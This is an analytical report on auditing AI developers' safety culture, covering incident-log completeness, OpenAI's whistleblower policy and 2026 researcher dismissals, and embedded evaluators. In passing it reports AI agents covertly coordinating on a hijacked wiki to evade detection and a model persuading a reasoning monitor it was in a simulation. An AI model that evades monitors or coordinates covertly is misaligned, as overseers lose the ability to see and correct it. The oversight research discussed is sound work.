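A company can also spoil the test by adding incidents to its log after the press reports them. The log would then contain every incident on the outside list and appear 100% complete. To prevent this, the auditor needs a copy or cryptographic hash of the log from before the outside list came out.

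Clerical errors can distort the estimate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with descriptions written by AI, and it lists the German wiki case twice, with the wrong date each time. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the event to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. It began in May 2026. If one of the six matches in the example were an incident like this, an auditor who matched by date would treat the two listings as separate incidents and match neither. The auditor would then count 13 outside incidents and only 5 matches, and the estimate would rise from 80 to 104.

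Anthropic's two searches were not independent. Anthropic ran both, knew what it was looking for, and relied on AI to read transcripts each time. The first round of searching found four incidents by August, and the search of 481 million transcripts found the same four. The formula therefore gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, or no missing incidents, but this estimate is reliable only if the searches were independent. Anthropic found that another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because Claude insisted it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. If both searches had a similar weakness, they would miss the same incidents and their results would still match. METR's investigation is a better second list, provided METR chooses its own search methods.

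California could collect separate lists of incidents from developers and the public without changing its law. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and lets members of the public report them too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. If it reviewed both, its annual summary could state how many incidents came from developers, how many from the public and how many from both, without naming any company. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that all three numbers may be close to zero for some time, and a broader definition would give the office enough incidents to compare.

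## Whistleblower channels and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often learn about an AI developer's safety problems before any regulator or victim does, so an outsider needs to know what happens to employees who speak up. OpenAI is the best company to study because by January 2026 it had published more about its reporting channel than any competitor, and in autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers. They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders.

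### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. *OpenAI #8*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reprints a statement by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April. He understood from the paperwork that he had 60 days to sign or lose his shares, and he refused.

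OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, but Piper found similar language in a document from 29 April. After her story, the company told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing promises unless they bound both sides. It still controlled who could sell shares and when, so former employees with unsold shares had some reason not to criticise it.

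For years, then, an auditor who interviewed former OpenAI employees could have heard very little criticism from people who weren't free to explain why. An auditor should read a company's exit agreements before drawing conclusions from how few former staff complain. Checking that OpenAI had a hotline would not have been enough. OpenAI (2026) says it introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, the same month as the last of the documents Piper found.

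### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Confidentiality agreements left them free to complain only to the company that might be causing the problem. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

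- Make no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't use vested equity to punish it.
- Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff also raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

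Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which is slight evidence that they did not feel safe giving their names.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to the last request. He thought it would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement, which could be dangerous and could damage the trust that had allowed employees of AI companies to talk about catastrophic risk in public for years. He has a point, since a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the signatories accepted that once an adequate internal process existed, staff should use it first. The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as adequate and who decides.

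OpenAI responded to the insiders' call by pointing to its integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked the company to describe its whistleblower channels and say "to whom those channels report". William Saunders, who signed the insiders' call, told the Senate that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions by itself (Saunders, 2024).

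### What OpenAI's policy promises

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. The new version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), answers the senators' question. The Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and coordinates the review. The policy covers contractors as well as employees, and it says OpenAI cannot use the line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter.

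It separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm someone. OpenAI promises considerably more to people who report misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A notice when the review ends |
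| What reviewers decide | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided, with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Later check on the reporter | Possible after 30–45 days, for some types of complaint | None mentioned |

There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, because two competent researchers can disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to judge who is right. But under this test, Compliance can close a concern without anyone deciding whether the danger is real.

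In 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a letter by members of Congress, who were relying on The New York Times. If those executives had the authority to decide and understood the risk, a Compliance review could have concluded that the process had worked. The policy allows Compliance to escalate a concern to senior leadership, to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or to the Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't say when Compliance must do so.

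Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy names regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and it recommends the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. Outside its European appendix, it does not mention journalists or private safety organisations such as METR. Its examples of misconduct include three that are relevant to the dismissals later that year: unauthorised disclosure to third parties, the use of non-approved communication channels and improper system access.

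OpenAI has met the first request of the "Right to Warn" letter in its standard exit papers, and has met part of the second. It has an anonymous channel, but its reports go to Compliance, and only Compliance can pass a concern on to the board's committee. No independent expert organisation receives reports. OpenAI has rejected the fourth request and still bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

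### How other developers compare

The most detailed outside review of the policy is *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies. AIWI had sent its criticisms of the 2024 policy to OpenAI's leaders and discussed them with the company. OpenAI said it began revising the policy before receiving these criticisms, so outsiders can't tell how much AIWI influenced the result.

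AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI was right to disclose the contact, since a reviewer has some reason to favor a policy that appears to follow its advice. That also makes the many remaining faults it listed easier to believe. The policy has no appeal process, and staff who disagree with an outcome have no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It's unclear how independent Compliance is from executives, or whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court.

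AIWI seems too generous when it praises OpenAI's two-day and 30-day deadlines as an answer to its complaint about poor communication with whistleblowers. OpenAI sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct, so a researcher who reports a dangerous model has no deadline to rely on.

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. This reporting policy is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover concerns about dangers that break no rule in the framework. But Anthropic has promised that complaints about the officer who normally receives them can go to the board, while AIWI found no separate process in OpenAI's policy for accusations against senior leaders.

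Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. All three say they have internal channels, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, which launched a campaign in 2025 to get such policies published. AIWI thinks the unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. This is plausible but hard to support, since a large company can run a competent compliance department without publishing its policies. AIWI itself had formed an "okay" impression of at least one company from talking to people there. When the campaign began, none of the major developers published how many reports they received or what came of them.

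### Which disclosures the law protects

California's SB 53 requires large developers to do more than OpenAI commits to in its policy. According to AIWI, they must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly progress updates to the person who reported, report quarterly on the channel to officers and directors, and notify staff of their rights every year. OpenAI's policy provides the channel but doesn't explicitly commit the company to the rest, though it may do all of it in practice. The law gives its rights to "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, whereas OpenAI lets anyone who works for it use the Integrity Line.

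Whether the law protects a whistleblower depends on who receives the disclosure as well as what it contains. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. An OpenAI researcher could therefore be protected for sending a document to the attorney general but not for sending the same document to METR. Brook Jackson lost her retaliation claim over the Pfizer vaccine trial for a similar reason, because the law did not protect the kind of thing she did.

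European law is broader on this point. The EU's whistleblower directive protects former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others, when they report breaches of EU law. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy explains that it can also cover public disclosure, including to the media or civil society groups, in limited circumstances:

- The person has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time.
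- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.
- The person reasonably believes that the authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

An OpenAI employee in Dublin might therefore be protected for making a disclosure that a colleague in San Francisco could be fired for. Since November 2025, the European AI Office has also run an online tool for anonymously reporting AI Act breaches.

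In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to cover safety concerns that existing statutes miss, especially outside California. Congress had not passed it when AIWI wrote in January 2026. The Supreme Court has ruled that the main federal law on financial whistleblowers protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it is little help to someone who reports only inside the company.

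AIWI warns that in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases brought against companies under federal law, the whistleblower had reported internally. Most whistleblowers try internal channels first, so this figure is not a strong reason to avoid them. About three-quarters of the people who received awards from the Commission had reported internally first, and the share must be higher among all whistleblowers, since many never report externally. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 90% of retaliation cases even if internal and external reports were equally risky.

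### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation and on its commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

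Each has given a different account of the reason OpenAI offered. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026) contain the fullest versions.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says that on his exit call OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she asked them to when she no longer needed it.

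On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI. It was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI had carried out and explained the firings was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to admit outside evaluators. They also denied being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about how OpenAI built its Astra model.

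OpenAI responded the next day. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

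According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, then wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, Constantin reported. They asked what the dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but the letter wasn't a subpoena, so OpenAI could answer as vaguely as it liked.

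By early December, no independent party with access to the evidence had published a finding. California's attorney general had issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the time of the firings, but it was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and the risks of OpenAI's models.

### What would decide between the accounts

The two sides' accounts are partly compatible because the sides can mean different things by retaliation. OpenAI defines it as adverse action against someone for using their rights under its policy, or action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Those rights include reporting internally and going to a public authority, but not speaking to METR. So OpenAI could have fired Korbak purely because of what he told METR and still believe that it had kept its promise and that the firing had nothing to do with safety concerns. Someone who thinks staff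 should be able to talk frankly to outside evaluators would call the same firing retaliation.

The timing also fits both accounts. OpenAI fired the three about five weeks after the METR and Redwood report embarrassed it. But The Information's article came out in those same weeks, and most companies would look for the source of a leak of technical secrets.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI was similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, says that OpenAI reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security and later fired him, officially for leaking. The supposed leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers after removing confidential details. He says OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. Mowshowitz points out that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. Two such disputes are more worrying than one, but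 not twice as worrying, because safety researchers probably talk to outside researchers more than most staff do. A company that enforced its confidentiality rules without any hostility to safety work would still catch them more often.

Most of what an outsider needs should be in records that already exist, and some of those records have a second holder.

| Question | What OpenAI should have | Second source |
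|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak tell METR more than OpenAI allowed? | His instructions as technical contact, and his work messages | METR's copies |
| Did Balesni share secrets? | The original documents and the versions he sent | The people who received them |
| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | Access logs, and her request to IT | Any copy of the request that she kept |
| When did the investigation begin, and why? | The order that opened it, with a date | None, unless OpenAI hired outside lawyers |
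| Did OpenAI treat other staff the same way? | Files on earlier breaches of the same rules | The employees involved |

An outsider would learn the most from the answer to the last question. If OpenAI's files showed that forty other employees had used disappearing messages for work and none had lost their jobs, its explanation would look like a pretext, even if the three had broken the rule. If it had already fired several salespeople for the same thing, the explanation would be much more convincing.

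The Signal chats are poor evidence for either side. Disappearing messages are used by people who leak secrets and by security researchers who want to keep less of their correspondence. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to the directors by disappearing email. Once the messages are gone, only the people in the chat can say what was in them.

On the public evidence, OpenAI could probably cite a real breach of its rules by at least one of the three. Wang confirms that she still had access to an inbox she no longer needed, although she blames IT. It is much less clear that OpenAI fired them for such breaches. The company has given no specific reasons in public, and Korbak says he never received any in writing. Employers have good reasons not to discuss individual staff in public, but the three could waive their privacy, and Balesni has invited OpenAI to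 write to them with its concerns.

The Safety and Security Committee could have a neutral lawyer read the file and publish a conclusion on each allegation. These conclusions would be more useful than the WilmerHale summary only if they covered whether each person broke a rule and how OpenAI had treated others who broke the same rule. The attorney general could get the same records without OpenAI's consent, if the inquiry extends to them.

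### How an outsider could test a reporting channel

Few disputes will get this much attention, so an auditor needs ways to test a channel when no one has complained in public. Reading the policy takes the least effort and can reveal gaps such as the missing deadlines for safety concerns. Comparing old and new versions shows what changed.

AIWI has asked companies to publish how many whistleblower reports they receive, how they resolve them, how many people complain of retaliation after reporting, and how much staff trust the system. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern, so it should be able to report the number of safety reports it received, the median number of days to a decision, and the share it escalated to the Safety and Security Committee. Under SB 53, directors should already be getting quarterly reports, which an auditor could compare with any published totals.

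An auditor could also use these figures to test the claim that the dismissals frightened OpenAI's staff. Suppose Compliance normally receives about ten safety reports a quarter and received two in the quarter after the firings. If reports arrive independently and the average had stayed at ten, the chance of receiving two or fewer in a quarter would be about 0.3%. The auditor would still need to rule out other explanations, such as a pause in testing that gave people less to report. Staff might also have started going to the attorney general instead of using the Integrity Line.

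An auditor can also use the anonymous line to report an invented but realistic safety problem, then record how long a reply takes, whether the concern reaches someone who understands it, and whether anyone tries to find out who sent it. OpenAI's policy treats a knowingly false report as bad faith, so the auditor would need permission in advance, ideally from the board's committee and without Compliance knowing. This test measures how well the company handles a report, but not whether employees dare to send one, because the auditor has no career at the company to lose.

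Anonymous surveys are better for that, though they have the same weaknesses as in the oil industry. The questions could draw on AIWI's interviews, in which one insider at an AI company felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure and another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI hears mainly from people interested in whistleblowing, so nobody knows how common these views are, but a survey of all staff could measure this.

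Finally, an auditor can follow what happens to people who report. Suppose eight employees sign a statement of safety concerns, and 15% of comparable staff leave in a typical year. If four of the eight leave within a year, the probability of at least that many departures by chance is only about 2%. But the reporters may have been unhappy already, and some may have left because the company ignored them, not because it punished them. The auditor should ask those who left why they did, and compare the pay, promotions and assignments of those who stayed with those of comparable staff. This method misses anonymous reporters, and milder punishments may not appear in personnel files.

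### What it means when nobody reports anything

A company may tell an auditor that its hotline received no safety concerns all year. This is stronger evidence that staff were afraid to report if they had many concerns than if they had few.

At a hypothetical open company, each real concern has a 50% chance of producing a report, while at a hypothetical fearful one the chance is 5%. If people decide independently and each of n concerns has probability p of producing a report, the probability that nobody reports anything is (1 − p)ⁿ.

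| Real concerns that year | Chance of no reports at the open company | Chance of no reports at the fearful company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

If employees had ten real concerns, silence is about 600 times as likely at the fearful company as at the other, so an auditor who began at even odds should be almost certain that people are afraid. If they had one concern, silence is only about twice as likely, and the auditor should be about 66% confident. If they had nothing to report, silence is equally likely at both companies, and the auditor should stay at even odds.

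The auditor usually doesn't know which row applies. If zero, one and ten concerns seem equally likely, the log would be empty about 50% of the time at the open company and 85% of the time at the fearful one. An auditor who finds an empty log can therefore be only about 63% confident that staff are afraid, so the log is weak evidence without an independent estimate of how many problems there were.

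Known incidents can give an auditor a minimum number of real concerns to compare with the number of reports. In the months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff twice noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, and two employees warned executives about monitoring. If the Integrity Line received no safety reports over the same period, an auditor should ask why.

A low number of hotline reports might still have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, and the two employees did go straight to executives. An auditor who counted only hotline reports would miss concerns raised this way. The count also has to include incident tickets, emails and objections at release reviews, which an auditor can find only by searching records that the company controls.

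The calculation also assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but in practice they watch what happens to one another. If colleagues see a company dismiss someone who raised concerns and hear no convincing reason, the chance of a report could fall for all ten concerns at once.

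## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators from other organisations. An employee too frightened to use a hotline might still talk to an outsider who works in the same building. In principle, the evaluators could check whether staff raise concerns and whether anyone listens. So far, their published assignments are almost entirely about the models.

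### METR's pilot in spring 2026

Outside evaluators used to test one model at a time, usually just before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explains why this approach misses a lot. It points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before the public gets it, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every place where staff use the model, or staff may ignore what the monitors flag. An evaluator who has only the finished model can't detect either problem.

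In February and March 2026, METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, tried a broader method, assessing four companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) instead of four models. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes the subject of the assessment as loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read those models' reasoning and review private evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents. METR published its findings in May under three headings: "means" (the harm agents could do), "motive" (why they might try) and "opportunity" (whether the company would give them the chance).

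The last heading is the closest to safety culture, because agents get opportunities when people skip a check or put off a repair. But METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. This arrangement probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it also let each of them hold back evidence of its own weaknesses.

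### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

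Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The Accord is much easier to satisfy than the chief executives' promises, because a company can "partner with" an evaluator while showing it very little. OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord but clearly falls short of Altman's promise.

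"Employee-like" is a vague term, but an outsider can test it by checking whether the evaluator can do what an ordinary employee can do without asking permission. The outsider could list such things as reading internal discussions or asking a colleague why a test failed, and check each one.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. By law, the Comptroller's examiners can investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks fund this supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose the examiners, withhold their pay or remove them. If the examiners find serious problems, the regulator can order changes, impose fines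 and bar executives from the industry.

METR has no such powers. It works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and unlike a bank examiner, it can't force the company to change anything. But METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners' reports are confidential and the public usually learns only about formal penalties.

Examiners with real powers don't always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

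People who work inside a bank for years may also come to see things the bank's way. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which let journalists hear how cautiously some of her colleagues dealt with the bank. Evaluators at an AI developer will face similar social pressure and will know the company can end the arrangement.

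### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

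OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each a separate subject:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and asks whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. The two also have a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
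- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, helps to monitor and debug training.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | The four assessors at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's own risk team has | Selected models, records and monitoring data, agreed separately with each assessor |
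| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Contact with staff | Desks in Anthropic's offices | Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Payment | None, though METR accepts free use of AI models | None for METR or Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but in Apollo's case not just because a finding is unfavourable |
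| Appeal | METR can tell readers that Anthropic removed something | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Right to describe limits | METR can say whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed | Apollo and Transluce can describe their working conditions and how these affected their conclusions |

Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be very useful, but outsiders should think of it as a consultant rather than an auditor.

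Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

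One of the restrictions on Transluce is that it can't publish any results about models OpenAI hasn't released, which could hide a great deal from the public. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was one of these, so if Transluce had found it misbehaving beforehand, its public report would have had to leave this out.

The board would still have heard about it, because the Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may prove the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives the committee information that management can't edit, which OpenAI's directors needed in 2023. An outsider could later ask to see what the committee did with that information.

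### How the right to describe limits has changed

A year earlier, OpenAI's assessors had far less freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time. Assessors normally needed approval to publish, as METR did for its gpt-oss-120b review, and the terms of the contract were themselves confidential. An assessor would have needed permission to tell anyone that OpenAI had refused it something important.

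Apollo used its new freedom in early December, three weeks after the pilot began, when it publicly complained that OpenAI had drawn the assignment too narrowly. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite result.

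The complaint is evidence that the right to describe limits works in practice, since Apollo criticised OpenAI while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation. It also lowers the value of a favourable report from the pilot, as Apollo has effectively told readers in advance. But describing limits doesn't remove them, and Apollo had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in real decisions.

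*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports another of OpenAI's conditions, that the company get time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal for security flaws, because an attacker could use a flaw that hasn't been fixed. It makes much less sense for findings about culture. If an evaluator finds that managers ignored four objections to a release, attackers can't exploit that finding, and the managers can't fix the problem in 90 days. But they could announce a new training course in that time, and the report would then come out alongside OpenAI's claim that it had already dealt with the problem.

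### Pre-approved contacts and internal messages

Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. For most technical questions, this is only a nuisance, because an engineer who can explain how a monitor works has no reason to mind if the company knows about the conversation.

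An engineer who wants to say that a manager told them to ignore the monitor has good reason to mind. The rule therefore screens out the employees an auditor of safety culture would most want to meet. They can still report their concerns elsewhere, including to the California attorney general's hotline, but those reports don't go to the evaluator working inside the company.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Those messages could reveal objections that never reached a formal record. Von Arx thinks only two of the assessors can really talk to employees. She argued that such conversations show outsiders what they have missed.

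OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no industry standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and there is a process for getting formal statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims being assessed.

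This answer is fair given what OpenAI hired the four to do. An evaluator checking whether a model deceived its developers needs training records more than office conversation, and Slack would expose a lot of unrelated private information. But the answer doesn't address the complaint that Altman promised something else. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but the difference between the promise and the terms is clear without his testimony.

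### The attestation rule

OpenAI also limits what evaluators can publish from their conversations with employees. According to Apollo's description, which Mowshowitz reprints, the team can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

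The rule works well enough for technical facts. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days in June. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and, if it finds one, publish without asking OpenAI for confirmation. If it can't see the logs, it can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, which is better evidence than an engineer's memory. The rule also stops casual remarks from being published as findings, which probably makes some people more willing to talk.

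Suppose an evaluator interviews twenty employees privately and fourteen say they would be afraid to object to a launch. None of the four assessors has an assignment like this. The evaluator would have three ways to proceed, none of which works well.

The first is to ask OpenAI to attest that its staff are afraid. No log records what employees feel, so OpenAI would have to ask them, and people who are afraid of the company have little reason to tell it so. OpenAI might also want to know who had told the evaluator this, which would put those fourteen people at risk. Its lawyers would probably advise against signing, because former employees could use the statement in court.

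Korbak, Wang and Balesni claim in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's dismissal of them left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI would have difficulty attesting to this, because doing so would come close to conceding that the three were right about the effect of dismissing them.

The second way is to establish the finding independently. Fear leaves little evidence, and the evaluator can't read the messages that might contain some of it. Former employees could help, if they feel free to talk. So could the number of hotline reports before and after a dismissal, if OpenAI shares it. An anonymous survey would be better, but survey answers are also employee statements, so OpenAI could argue that the attestation rule covers them. An evaluator who wants to study culture should settle that question before starting.

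The third way is to ask, accept the refusal and report it. How much readers learn from this depends on whether the evaluator can name the subject. Suppose evaluators would hear enough about fear to ask for an attestation at 80% of companies where staff are afraid and at 10% of companies where they aren't, and that every company refuses. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that the company refused to attest to a finding about fear should then be about 89% confident that staff are afraid:

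0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If the report states only that the company declined some requests, the reader learns very little. Companies refuse requests for many reasons, so perhaps 90% of the fearful companies and 70% of the others would have refused at least one. A reader who was 50% confident that the company was fearful would become only about 56% confident.

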